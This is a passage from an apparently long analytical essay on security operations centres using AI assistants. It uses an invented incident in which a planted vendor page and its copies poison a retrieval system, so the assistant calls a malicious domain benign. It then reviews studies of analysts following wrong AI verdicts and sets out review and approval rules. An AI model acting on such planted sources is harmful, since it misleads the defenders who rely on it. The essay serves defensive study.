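"Quarterly ransomware report 2025" and "Quarterly ransomware report 2026" share three of five distinct words, a similarity score of 0.6. The system's looser setting would treat them as the same document because it accepts any score of 0.34 or higher. That setting may be adequate for scoring a benchmark, but an attacker can easily copy a title.

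### Who wrote it, and when?

Intelligence services use the Admiralty system to grade reports, with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. SANS, a security training organisation, explains the system for people who work with cyber threat intelligence and links it to *AJP-2.1*, NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures. The US Army includes a version in an appendix to its manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations*.

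| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Grading the source and the claim separately is useful because a reliable source can be wrong, as vendors were in the VirusTotal episode, and an unreliable one can be right. A single trust score would hide this. Even with two grades, a good letter grade for the source may lead readers to think better of a weak claim.

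F means there isn't enough information to judge the source, and 6 means the same for the claim, so neither is a low grade. A vendor's website that appeared three weeks ago has no track record, so it gets an F. If no other information supports or contradicts its claim about the domain, the claim gets a 6.

The wording of grade 1 matters a great deal for poisoned intelligence. The table follows *Admiralty Scale*, a set of tags that software can store with a document and show beside it. It labels grade 1 "Confirmed by other sources". The Army's version requires confirmation by independent sources, according to the encyclopaedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*. Under the looser wording, a hurried analyst might count the feed and the community entry as confirmation of the notice. The Army's wording rules this out because neither is independent.

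The US intelligence rules require more than grades. Another directive, *ICD 203*, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and the sourcing directive sets out how. Each citation should lead to the most original source and include its date and an identifier that lets a reader retrieve it. A short description should cover anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, access to the facts, motives and possible deception. For the support page, an analyst could act more easily on "Unknown vendor, page three weeks old, author may own the domain" than on "F6".

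The directive also lists the sources a judgement depends on separately from those that only give background. An assistant could do the same, so that a respected report it hardly used doesn't make the verdict look better supported than it is. Federal News Network reports that a standard signed in December 2024 added citation rules for open sources, commercial data and AI-generated material. Because the standard is unclassified, a company can adopt parts of it.

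Both doctrines make exceptions for emergencies. NATO allows staff to pass on urgent material before processing it, with caveats, and the US directive allows up to 30 days to add missing sources. In a SOC, this exception suits an urgent warning better than a finding that an alert is harmless, since few people return to a closed alert to complete its citations.

### Shared origins and outside evidence in the invented incident

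The table applies the six questions to the assistant's answer about vaultsync.example. As before, all the details are invented.

| Question | What the analyst would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the source exist? | The knowledge base holds all three pages | Pass |
| 2. Does the passage support the claim? | All three link the domain to backup software | Pass |
| 3. Did the answer depend on it? | The verdict loses its support when all three are removed together | Pass |
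| 4. Who wrote it, and when? | An unknown vendor published the notice three weeks before the alert | Doubtful |
| 5. Do the citations share one origin? | The feed and the community entry both repeat the notice | Three sources become one |
| 6. Does evidence that the attacker could not write agree? | The asset record lists no such vendor, the server's owner has never heard of it, and an older report links the address to criminals | Fail |

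The assistant cited real pages, reported them accurately and used them to form its answer. A system that scored only citation support and faithfulness would therefore rate the answer highly.

Question 5 shows that the sources that seem to agree are not independent. The analyst can follow each page's links and compare dates and wording, since a copy often repeats an unusual phrase or a mistake. Here the feed's text is identical to the notice, and the community member links to the notice. Paraphrased copies are harder to recognise, especially when a language model has rewritten them. If the analyst can't tell where a page got its information, it is safer not to count that page as separate support.

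The answer now depends on one page whose author may own the domain. It could still be right, because a genuine new vendor might also have a three-week-old page that others copied. The analyst needs evidence from a source the attackers could not have written.

Answering question 6 reveals the error. The asset record lists no backup product, which is weak evidence because such records are often incomplete, but it does list the server's owner. When called, the owner confirms that the nightly backup goes to a storage system inside the building and that nobody installed anything from this vendor. The purchasing department has no contract with the vendor either.

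The analyst can also search again using the IP address in the alert instead of the domain name. That search returns the list of address ranges that the three copies had pushed out of the assistant's five passages. The threat report is two years old, so the criminals might since have given up those addresses. Still, the report and the owner's answer together give the analyst good reason to treat the server as compromised.

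Attackers may be able to alter some of the internal evidence that an analyst uses to check an answer. If they control the finance server, they may be able to change its list of installed software, so the analyst should not rely on that list to confirm the vendor. If they have also stolen an employee's account, they may be able to edit a wiki page or an asset record, so the analyst should check when it was last changed. Records from network equipment and a conversation with the owner are much harder for attackers to tamper with.

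### Do people check citations?

A check works only if someone does it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citation, one or five, and in some of the groups with citations, these were random web addresses taken from other people's questions.

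Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. *Verified Misguidance*, by contrast, cites research in which more citations made answers seem more credible, whether or not the citations supported them.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weaker than for citations in general. In their statistical model, a valid citation raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation, and a random one raised it by 0.27 points less than that. Random citations therefore scored about 0.12 or 0.13 points above no citation, and the paper doesn't test whether this small difference could be due to chance. The paper directly compares random citations with no citation only for random citations that participants had checked. Answers with those citations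 averaged 7.55 for trust, slightly below answers with no citation, and the difference was not significant.

The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results probably look more certain than they are. Even the "valid" citations were the top Google results for an answer the chatbot had already written, and nobody confirmed that they supported it.

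Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 58% of those who saw citations never checked any. Hovering over a citation number to reveal its web address counted as a check, even if the participant never read the page. People who checked reported lower trust, but the study can't show whether checking reduced their trust or doubt led them to check. When participants checked a random citation, their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not clearly fall.

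SOC analysts have more at stake than these participants and are trained to investigate, so they may check more often. But they also work under time pressure, and an analyst who sees three citations under a plausible answer could easily assume the assistant has already checked it.

### Designs that make the check quick

The way an assistant displays its sources determines how much work each question takes.

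| Design | What the analyst sees | Questions it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered links | A number, with the address on hover | 1 | The analyst has to open and search every page |
| Quoted passages | The exact supporting text beside each claim | 1 and 2 | A false page provides equally good quotations |
| Source details | Author, date, Admiralty grades and a short description | 4 | Somebody has to keep the grades up to date |
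| Grouping by origin | One entry for the original, with its copies folded underneath | 5 | It can miss paraphrased copies |
| Removal test | The answer without a chosen source or group | 3 | It needs extra model runs and correct grouping |
| Internal evidence | Asset record, contracts and the owner's contact details | 6 | Records may be missing or out of date |

Quoted passages improve on numbered links because an ordinary program can confirm that a quotation matches the saved text word for word. The analyst then only has to judge whether it supports the claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* tested a system that requires citations in a fixed structure. If the model gets the structure wrong, the system retries up to three times and then answers "Cannot answer using provided documents." This produced more and better citations than leaving the format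 to the model. In the tests, models also favoured documents near the start of the list when choosing what to cite, which helps an attacker whose page ranks first in the search.

Quotations, like the Companion's screenshots, may increase trust in a poisoned answer unless the screen also shows where the text came from.

Grouping sources by origin and showing internal evidence would probably help more against poisoned intelligence than better links would. In the invented incident, the assistant could show one line under its verdict: "1 origin, 2 copies, first published 3 weeks ago, no matching internal record." Without opening a page, the analyst would see the answers to questions 4 and 5 and an early warning sign on question 6. Ordinary software should produce that line from stored dates, links and records, because a model that has read the planted text might soften it.

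No published user study appears to compare these designs. A SOC could run a small one by giving analysts closed cases with known outcomes, adding a false page to some of them, and measuring how often and how quickly the analysts find the error with each display. The study should include cases with a genuine new vendor, since a display that makes analysts doubt every recent source would slow them down without making them more accurate.

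## How often analysts follow wrong advice

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, the harm depends on what the analyst does next. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from this bias. A person makes an error of commission by following incorrect advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

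In the invented incident, an analyst could make an error of commission by closing the alert because the assistant called vaultsync.example benign. The analyst could also make an error of omission by never looking up the IP address, because the answer didn't mention the criminals' address ranges. Citations don't help with omissions, since an answer doesn't cite the evidence it leaves out.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output from an assistant when a reasonable check would have exposed the error. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour rather than a feeling. An analyst can distrust the assistant and still accept its answer to save time. People also ignore good advice, so a useful test has to count both errors.

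### What practitioners worry about

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for a study published in August 2026. German public research bodies and a company, nicos AG, supported the work. The researchers showed each participant five risks of language models: invented facts, bias, declining performance, data leaks and over-reliance. In almost all the interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest rating, mainly because it could let a real attack through.

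The researchers left poisoning and prompt injection off the list because they wanted to cover consequences, not methods of attack. Many participants raised these attacks anyway. The ranking therefore doesn't show that practitioners fear over-reliance more than poisoning. The two are also linked, since a poisoned answer usually does damage only when analysts over-rely on it.

A few participants admitted they did not always verify the model's output. The real number may be higher, since people tend to overstate how carefully they check. One SOC manager said that when the tool works, someone skips a review because that is easier, and skipping becomes a habit.

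Participants named seven human factors behind over-reliance. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Factor | Practitioners' explanation | Example from the vaultsync.example alert |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust automated suggestions more than seniors do | A new analyst doesn't find it odd that backup software contacts a server every minute |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | The analyst no longer searches by IP address, because the assistant usually does the searching |
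| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift towards accepting answers uncritically | The team closes backup alerts on the assistant's word because this has never gone wrong |
| Time pressure | A heavy workload makes the model's answer a tempting shortcut | Forty alerts are waiting, and reaching the server's owner takes ten minutes |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired people have less capacity for critical evaluation | The alert arrives at the end of a night shift |
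| Presentation bias | A model can explain a wrong answer coherently | The answer neatly accounts for the 60-second interval |
| Identification | Analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI system | The ticket says "assistant verdict: benign", and nobody feels that they made the decision |

These are practitioners' explanations, and the study did not measure how much each factor matters. An attacker could make at least two of the factors worse, by setting off dozens of harmless alerts before the real one and by writing the text that the assistant repeats.

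Many participants wanted to see the model's reasoning and sources so that they could check its answers. One analyst objected that citations are not always reliable, and an engineer warned that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

Earlier research is mixed on whether explanations help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a SOC that deployed an explainable AI tool and saw no improvement in analysts' accuracy.

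Most of the practitioners wanted models to lean towards false alarms, because a person can review and discard them. But one manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, and an analyst who has dismissed many such alerts may be glad to accept an answer that attributes the activity to "backup software".

### Microsoft's test of planted errors

The best available measurement of how often analysts follow wrong advice comes from Microsoft's trial of its own product, an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. Bono, who works for Microsoft, reports the trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025).

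The trial randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 real emails. One group of 52 had no help. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI system had set it. Participants earned more for working faster and for judging more accurately.

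The paper's main results are large. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdict accuracy was 77% better. That second figure refers to the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of emails called malicious that really were) with recall (the share of malicious emails found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both results assume that analysts see only the emails the agent flags and that the product closes the rest, which is how it works. They also assume that the agent makes no mistakes. It judged all 93 emails in the trial's collection correctly, but on larger samples Microsoft measured its precision and recall at about 80%.

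With an agent of that quality and 20% malicious email, the gain falls from 6.5 times to 3.1 times. About 83% of the gain came from giving analysts fewer emails to read, rather than from the verdicts and explanations.

Because the agent had made no errors on these emails, Bono planted some. He labelled a few malicious emails benign and gave each one an explanation that suited a similar, genuine email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a real Microsoft 365 message. He also labelled some harmless emails malicious. Each analyst's queue contained one planted error of each kind, though only the group shown the agent's verdicts saw the false labels.

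| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong with the agent | Wrong without help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly labelled | 12% | 18% | 6 points fewer (not significant) |
| Harmless, correctly labelled | 14% | 35% | 21 points fewer |
| Malicious, falsely labelled benign | 46% | 17% | 29 points more |
| Harmless, falsely labelled malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points more (not significant) |

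Of the analysts who saw a false "benign" verdict, 46% (about 26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) of those without help. Most unaided analysts recognised these emails as malicious, so the emails contained enough evidence to identify the attack, and the extra misses fit the definition of over-reliance. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 12 to 46 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that the false verdict increased misses.

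Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the unaided group. But the same rough calculation for false "malicious" verdicts gives a range from 13 points fewer errors to 24 points more, so the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect from those verdicts.

The order of the queue may explain part of the 29-point gap. Analysts with the agent saw the emails it called benign one after another, and 19 of those 20 verdicts were right. Another group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts. Its results on the planted errors could show how much the order mattered, but the paper does not report them.

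Participants were using the agent for the first time, so months of habit can't explain why so many followed it. The researchers had told them that about 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues. Accepting a benign verdict was therefore usually correct, and an attacker who can control one verdict can exploit the trust that this accuracy creates.

Analysts with less than a year in the job found 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others, so inexperience doesn't explain much here either. Bono suggests that juniors handle more reported phishing in their daily work, so recent practice with a task may protect an analyst better than seniority.

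### Other studies of assisted analysts

The 148-person study in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) also found a benefit. The Alliance, an industry non-profit, randomly assigned participants to investigate two simulated alerts either by hand or with a product from Dropzone AI. Those using the product finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) credits the report to itself and Dropzone. It describes Dropzone as a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence on the content. Dropzone AI (2025) calls the research both a partnership and an independent study. The Alliance's staff did the analysis, but Dropzone helped produce a report about its own product, so the study was not fully independent.

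The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. The Alliance reports improvements of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% against 86% for the first alert and 85% against 81% for the second. These are relative improvements of about 13% and 5%. The two sets may come from different measures.

Both groups were about equally confident in their findings, but someone who accepts a wrong answer may feel as sure as someone who has checked a right one. Equal confidence therefore can't show that participants avoided over-relying on the product, although Virtualization Review takes it as a sign that they did. The study concentrated on alerts where a person has to validate a malicious finding. A SOC worried about false reassurance would need to test cases in which the assistant calls a real attack harmless.

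In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) ran two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. The students with access to language models did better on most easy and medium tasks. For example, 88% of them correctly judged that one legitimate email was not phishing, compared with 18% of the unaided students. However, the study found problems on harder questions.

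The right answer to one hard question was sharing threat intelligence, but several students in the model group chose automated response or deception technology. They also often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against stealthy intruders and unknown software flaws, where it helps little. The researchers conclude that users accept confident but incorrect output.

The students may have followed wrong suggestions from the models, but the paper doesn't report what the models told them. Some students also answered the more demanding questions without using a model. The results show only that a group with access to models gave some wrong answers.

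Pekaric and colleagues also report that students with higher scores for resilience, the ability to recover from stress, benefited more from the models. In the model group, resilience correlated strongly with accuracy overall (0.92, where 1 means the rankings match exactly), but on hard tasks the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. These results come from ten students whose resilience scores barely differed, which is too little evidence for a SOC to decide who should use an assistant.

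### Why average gains do not carry over to an attack

An average counts every case, including the many where the assistant is right. An attacker needs the assistant to be wrong about one particular case. The phishing trial has enough detail to show the difference. If r is the share of malicious emails that the agent labels correctly, and analysts review every email, the share they miss is:

missed = r × 12% + (1 − r) × 46%

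The 12% and 46% are the analysts' error rates on malicious emails with correct and false labels. Without help, analysts missed about 18%.

| Situation | Missed if analysts review everything | Missed if the product closes emails it calls benign |
|---|---|---|
| The agent labels every malicious email correctly | 12% | 12% |
| The agent labels 80% correctly | 19% | 30% |
| An attacker has got this email labelled benign | 46% | 100% |

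On these figures, an agent has to label about 82% of malicious emails correctly before analysts who review every email miss fewer malicious ones than they would alone. This threshold is rough because the difference between 12% and 18% could be due to chance. The last row doesn't depend on the agent's average accuracy, so even an agent that is right 99% of the time doesn't protect analysts from the email that an attacker has prepared.

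Bono argues that the product should keep closing emails it considers benign, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and reviewing them takes time. This is reasonable when errors are rare and accidental, but less so when an attacker chooses them. Review caught 54% of the planted cases, and automatic closing would have caught none.

An attacker can also choose a subject on which analysts have little evidence. The emails in the trial contained visible signs of phishing, but a log entry for a new domain may not. Unaided analysts tend to make different mistakes, whereas one poisoned page can lead an assistant to give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Two-person approval is therefore weaker when the second person reads only that answer.

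In *Mitigating GenAI-Powered Evidence Pollution for Out-Of-Context Misinformation Detection* (2025), twenty people judged claims before and after reading evidence that contained AI-generated falsehoods. They reversed 42% of their initially correct judgements. The figure doesn't apply directly to SOC analysts, because the claims were general misinformation and the participants weren't doing SOC work, but it suggests that forming an opinion first only partly protects people from false evidence.

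### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment in which SOC analysts receive poisoned answers with and without citations. Thurner and colleagues list a similar experiment as future work, in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure while researchers vary the model's reasoning, citations and confidence indicators.

Several studies come close to measuring how often analysts follow wrong advice. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares four styles of explanation for AI advice on security alerts. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) covers sources, but for general questions to ChatGPT. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a 40-person triage trial that its researchers had not yet run. Ding and colleagues' experiment on citations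 measured how far people trusted a chatbot, not whether they acted on false answers.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) offers a design to borrow. Its researchers made about 30% of an AI system's answers wrong and had people check them using the original document, three retrieved passages or the model's own explanation. In a SOC version, working analysts would investigate closed cases in a copy of a real environment, with logs, asset records and someone playing the server's owner. Random assignment would put them in one of four groups:

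- no assistant
- answers without citations
- answers with ordinary citations
- answers with citations grouped by origin

Most answers would be correct. A few would contain ordinary mistakes, where the cited page does not support the claim. In the poisoned answers, the cited pages would support the claim but trace back to one planted source, and evidence elsewhere in the environment would contradict the claim. Some poisoned answers should call an attack harmless and others call a healthy system infected, because the phishing trial suggests analysts treat these two kinds of error differently.

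The main measure would be how often analysts accept a poisoned answer. The researchers should also record how often analysts reject a correct one, how long each case takes, and whether they consult anything beyond the cited pages.

Poisoned cases have to be rare, since analysts who meet several will start looking for them. This makes the experiment expensive. If each analyst sees one poisoned case, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is:

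n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates in the two groups. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. If 46% of analysts accept the poisoned answer without citations and 26% accept it with them, each group needs about 87 analysts. The two groups together would need slightly more people than Microsoft recruited for three. To detect a fall from 46% to 36%, each group would need about 376 analysts.

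Analysts will probably accept fewer ordinary mistakes when answers include citations, but they may not accept fewer poisoned answers, because the cited pages support them. If the experiment found this, a SOC could not count citations as a defence against poisoning unless grouping them by origin led analysts to accept fewer poisoned answers.

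## Matching the review to the decision

A SOC can't check every answer as thoroughly as the one about vaultsync.example. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a mid-sized organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 750 hours, the work of nearly 94 analysts on eight-hour shifts without a break. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which presents the company's AI platform as a solution, but the calculation is correct. A SOC therefore has to decide in advance which answers deserve a careful review.

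### RAG-H's three classes

Ceraku includes a rule for this in RAG-H, which sorts the assistant's output by what it asks the SOC to do.

| Class | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Threat summaries, explanations of indicators | The system logs the output automatically |
| Advisory | Recommendations, suggested mitigations | An analyst has to approve |
| Critical | Blocking an address, isolating a machine | An analyst has to approve, and the evidence has to reach a threshold |

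A second rule concerns the quality of the evidence. The system combines its trust signals into a score T between 0 and 1. It also sets a flag, Δ, to 1 if it finds a contradiction while retrieving passages or writing the answer. It permits automated action only if:

T ≥ τ and Δ = 0

Here τ is a threshold that the SOC chooses. If the score is too low or the system finds any contradiction, it blocks automated action and sends the case to an analyst. The analyst receives the proposed action, the score, the contradictions, the supporting evidence and a short explanation.

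The two rules fit together awkwardly because the first requires approval for every recommendation and action, which leaves little to automate when a score is high. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) instead proposes five levels of AI autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, with trust thresholds that depend on the task. Separate thresholds seem sensible, because evidence that is good enough for a summary may not justify disconnecting a server.

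The contradiction rule also works only if the contradicting evidence reaches the system. In the invented incident, the three copies of the notice agreed, and the list of address ranges never reached the model, so the system might well have found no contradiction. An attacker could also plant contradictions to send harmless cases to analysts and use up their time.

### Closing an alert is a decision too

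RAG-H's table has no entry for closing an alert. "This domain is benign" explains an indicator, so the system would probably class it as informational and only log it. In Ceraku's tests, RAG-H also produced outputs labelled as verdicts, but she doesn't place them in any of the three classes.

An analyst who reads that sentence may close the alert. Reopening it takes one click, but somebody first has to suspect that the decision was wrong, and a closed alert rarely gives anyone a reason to. When a SOC judges how reversible a decision is, it should therefore consider how soon anyone would notice an error as well as how easily it could undo the action.

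### Sorting decisions by cost, reversibility and urgency

The table sorts some common decisions by three properties. The entries are judgements about a typical organisation.

| Decision | Cost of an error | Reversing an error | Harm from waiting | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a summary of a threat report | Low | Easy | Very little | Record and sample |
| Close a routine alert that the organisation's own logs explain | Usually low | Easy, if anyone notices | A growing backlog | Record and sample |
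| Close an alert because an outside source calls the indicator safe | Moderate to high | Easy, if anyone notices | Little | One analyst reads the sources |
| Isolate one staff laptop | Low | Minutes | High if the attack is real | One analyst, after the action if necessary |
| Close an alert on a critical server | Very high | Easy, but often too late | Little | Two people and outside evidence |
| Isolate a critical server | High | Hours, if services have to restart | High if the attack is real | Two people and outside evidence, with a temporary block meanwhile |
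| Wipe and rebuild a machine | High, because it destroys evidence | Impossible | Low once the SOC has isolated the machine | Two people and outside evidence |
| Name the attacker in public | High | Almost impossible | Low | Two people and outside evidence |

For the lightest review, the SOC records the answer, its sources and the analyst's action, and someone later rechecks a random sample. Suppose 2% of routine closures are wrong and a reviewer rechecks 20 a week. The chance of finding at least one error is:

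1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

After four weeks and 80 checks, the chance of finding a recurring weakness rises to 80%. Sampling therefore finds such weaknesses fairly soon, but it offers little protection against a single planted answer. If the sample covers 5% of closures, the one alert that an attacker has prepared has only a 5% chance of being rechecked. A SOC can raise that chance by also rechecking every closure that relied on a source less than, say, 30 days old.

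In a one-analyst review, the analyst opens the cited passages, answers the six questions in the citation check and writes down why the evidence is sufficient.

A high-impact decision needs two people, both named in the ticket, and at least one relevant fact from a source outside the assistant's knowledge base, such as the system's owner or a record from network equipment. It is better to settle who is responsible for a model's mistake before a customer asks. One head of security interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked whether it is the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security or the vendor.

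### What official guidance covers

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that an organisation's policies include criteria for choosing a response in different situations. It also advises organisations to rank their systems and data by importance. An analyst on a night shift can then see at once whether an alert concerns a critical server.

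NIST doesn't try to write those criteria for everyone because, according to its *Incident Response*, the details change too often and vary too much between organisations to maintain in a single fixed publication. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) standardises procedures for US federal civilian agencies, and CISA suggests future versions may help other organisations.

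Guidance on overseeing AI in security work is still in draft. NIST took public comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary profile covering AI and cybersecurity. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft advises organisations to define when they will disable an AI system's autonomy during a response. National Law Review lists further recommendations, including making a person responsible for the system's actions and setting clear rules on who approves AI-assisted defence.

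Finding a planted document in the knowledge base would be a good reason to suspend the assistant's autonomy. A SOC should set such conditions in advance, given the UK National Cyber Security Centre's warning about prompt injection. The details of NIST's advice may change, since it held a workshop in January 2026 to inform the next draft.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

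p × c × L > R + D

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, c is the share of errors that the review catches, and L is the loss avoided by catching one. R is the cost of the reviewers' time, and D is the cost of delay. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Decision | p | c | L | Benefit, p × c × L | Cost, R + D | Review first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a summary of a threat report | 5% | 70% | $200 | $7 | $20 | No |
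| Close a routine alert on a laptop | 0.1% | 70% | $20,000 | $14 | $15 | Barely not |
| Close an alert on the finance server | 2% | 70% | $400,000 | $5,600 | $60 | Yes |
| Isolate a staff laptop | 20% | 70% | $300 | $42 | $415 | No, act and then review |
| Isolate the finance server | 20% | 70% | $60,000 | $8,400 | $3,230 | Yes |

Delay costs almost nothing when the decision is whether to close an alert, because the alert simply stays open. It matters much more when the decision is whether to contain an attack. For the laptop, the calculation assumes an 80% chance that the attack is real, losses of $50 a minute while it continues, and a ten-minute review:

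D = 0.8 × $50 × 10 = $400

The reviewer's time adds $15. For the finance server, assuming losses of $200 a minute and a 20-minute review, the estimated delay cost is $3,200, and the reviewers' time adds $30.

A SOC rarely knows these numbers precisely, but in some cases it doesn't need to. Given the table's other figures, reviewing closures on the finance server would pay for itself even if only one in about 4,700 were wrong. The routine laptop alert is much closer to breaking even. If the chance of error doubled to 0.2%, the benefit would be $28, enough to make the review worthwhile.

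An attacker can raise p, the probability that a verdict is wrong, and lower the share of errors that review catches. When a verdict relies on a recent page from an unknown author, p should be higher than the assistant's average error rate. The share of errors caught depends on what the reviewer reads. Someone who only rereads the poisoned pages may catch almost none of the errors those pages cause, however long the review takes.

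### Why two reviewers may be no better than one

Two-person approval seems to offer strong protection. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is:

30% × 30% = 9%

More generally, the two reviewers' combined miss rate is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the chance that the second misses an error the first has missed. If both read the same poisoned page and believe it for the same reason, that chance could be 100%. Together they would then miss 30% of errors, the same as the first reviewer alone.

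Microsoft's phishing trial gives a rough idea of how much a better arrangement could help. The table combines two miss rates from the trial, 46% when the agent gave a false "benign" verdict and 17% without the agent.

| What the two reviewers see | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the false verdict | 21% | 46% |
| Only the first sees it | 8% | 17% |
| Neither sees it | 3% | 17% |

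If the second reviewer never sees the assistant's verdict, the pair can't miss more than that person would miss alone. An attack that leaves fewer visible traces than a phishing email would probably raise all these figures, but starting separately should still help. The second reviewer should therefore begin with the alert and the raw evidence, and read the assistant's answer only after reaching a conclusion.

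Some SOCs already require two approvals for work that isn't urgent. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues that one person writes a playbook and at least two people must approve it before the team releases it. This rule suits playbooks well because a mistake in one repeats every time the playbook runs. During a night shift, the second approver may have to be a colleague on call.

Two security engineers, Ankit Gupta of Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods, described a simpler rule at a conference in March 2026. They called it "no gate, no action", according to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026). Their assistants could only read data by default, and an analyst had to approve every response. They reported a 22% fall in the average time to respond, so the assistants saved time even with human approval. The figure is the presenters'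 own, and it doesn't show how much faster an automated response would have been. A SOC that adopts the rule should count closing an alert as an action that needs approval.

### Recording a judgement first

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they see a machine's recommendation. In a SOC, the ticketing system could hide the assistant's verdict until the analyst chooses "malicious", "benign" or "unsure" and writes down the main reason. An analyst who changes their judgement after seeing the verdict would have to name the evidence that changed it.

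Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before seeing the assistant's answer reduces over-reliance. This may be because the analyst has to look at the alert itself, and because any disagreement with the assistant becomes visible. An analyst who starts with the assistant's answer may never form a competing view.

The protection is only partial, as the misinformation experiment described earlier suggests. An analyst who knows nothing about a new domain can only record "unsure", and may then accept the assistant's answer. The first judgement should therefore include what evidence would settle the question. For the finance server, the analyst could write "ask the owner whether anyone installed backup software".

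The method also takes time, and analysts who must use it on every alert may start to click through it. It belongs mainly in the one-analyst and two-person reviews. A SOC could test it by measuring how often analysts accept planted errors with and without the extra step.

### Is delay worse than a mistaken lockout?

Two analysts interviewed by Thurner and colleagues disagreed about automated action. One argued that acting late is a greater risk than acting on a model's mistake. If the system accidentally locks an account, an administrator can unlock it the next day. The other considered automated action too risky and doubted it was feasible.

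Some evidence supports the first view. The SANS Institute paper cites CrowdStrike's estimate that attackers take 48 minutes on average to "break out", or move from the first machine they compromise to others. A careful review could use up much of that time. SANS also estimates that AI-run attacks gain higher privileges and spread through networks about 47 times faster than human benchmarks. If that ratio applied to the 48-minute average, breakout would take about one minute, which is too little time for any human review. This calculation is only illustrative, because SANS's estimate combines several pieces of research.

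The head of security at one large company told Thurner and colleagues that it already uses a language-model application to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which occur when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Those alerts suit automation because the question is narrow and the login records come from the company's own systems.

The argument for caution is stronger when a mistake affects more than one person. A SOC manager in the same study gave the examples of blocking a legitimate partner's domain and isolating a critical server, both of which disrupt business. Gupta and Mittal also warned that a wrong automated action can create a new incident.

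The two analysts may disagree less than it seems. Locking an ordinary user's account causes little disruption and is easy to undo, but neither is true of locking a server that processes payments. The first analyst is probably right about single accounts and laptops, and the second about shared systems.

### A false alarm in Vermont

One indicator can justify a small response without justifying a large one, as in the case of Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont. In December 2016, the US government published technical indicators that it associated with Russian hacking. The utility searched its systems and found that a laptop had connected to one of the listed IP addresses. The laptop was not connected to the electricity grid.

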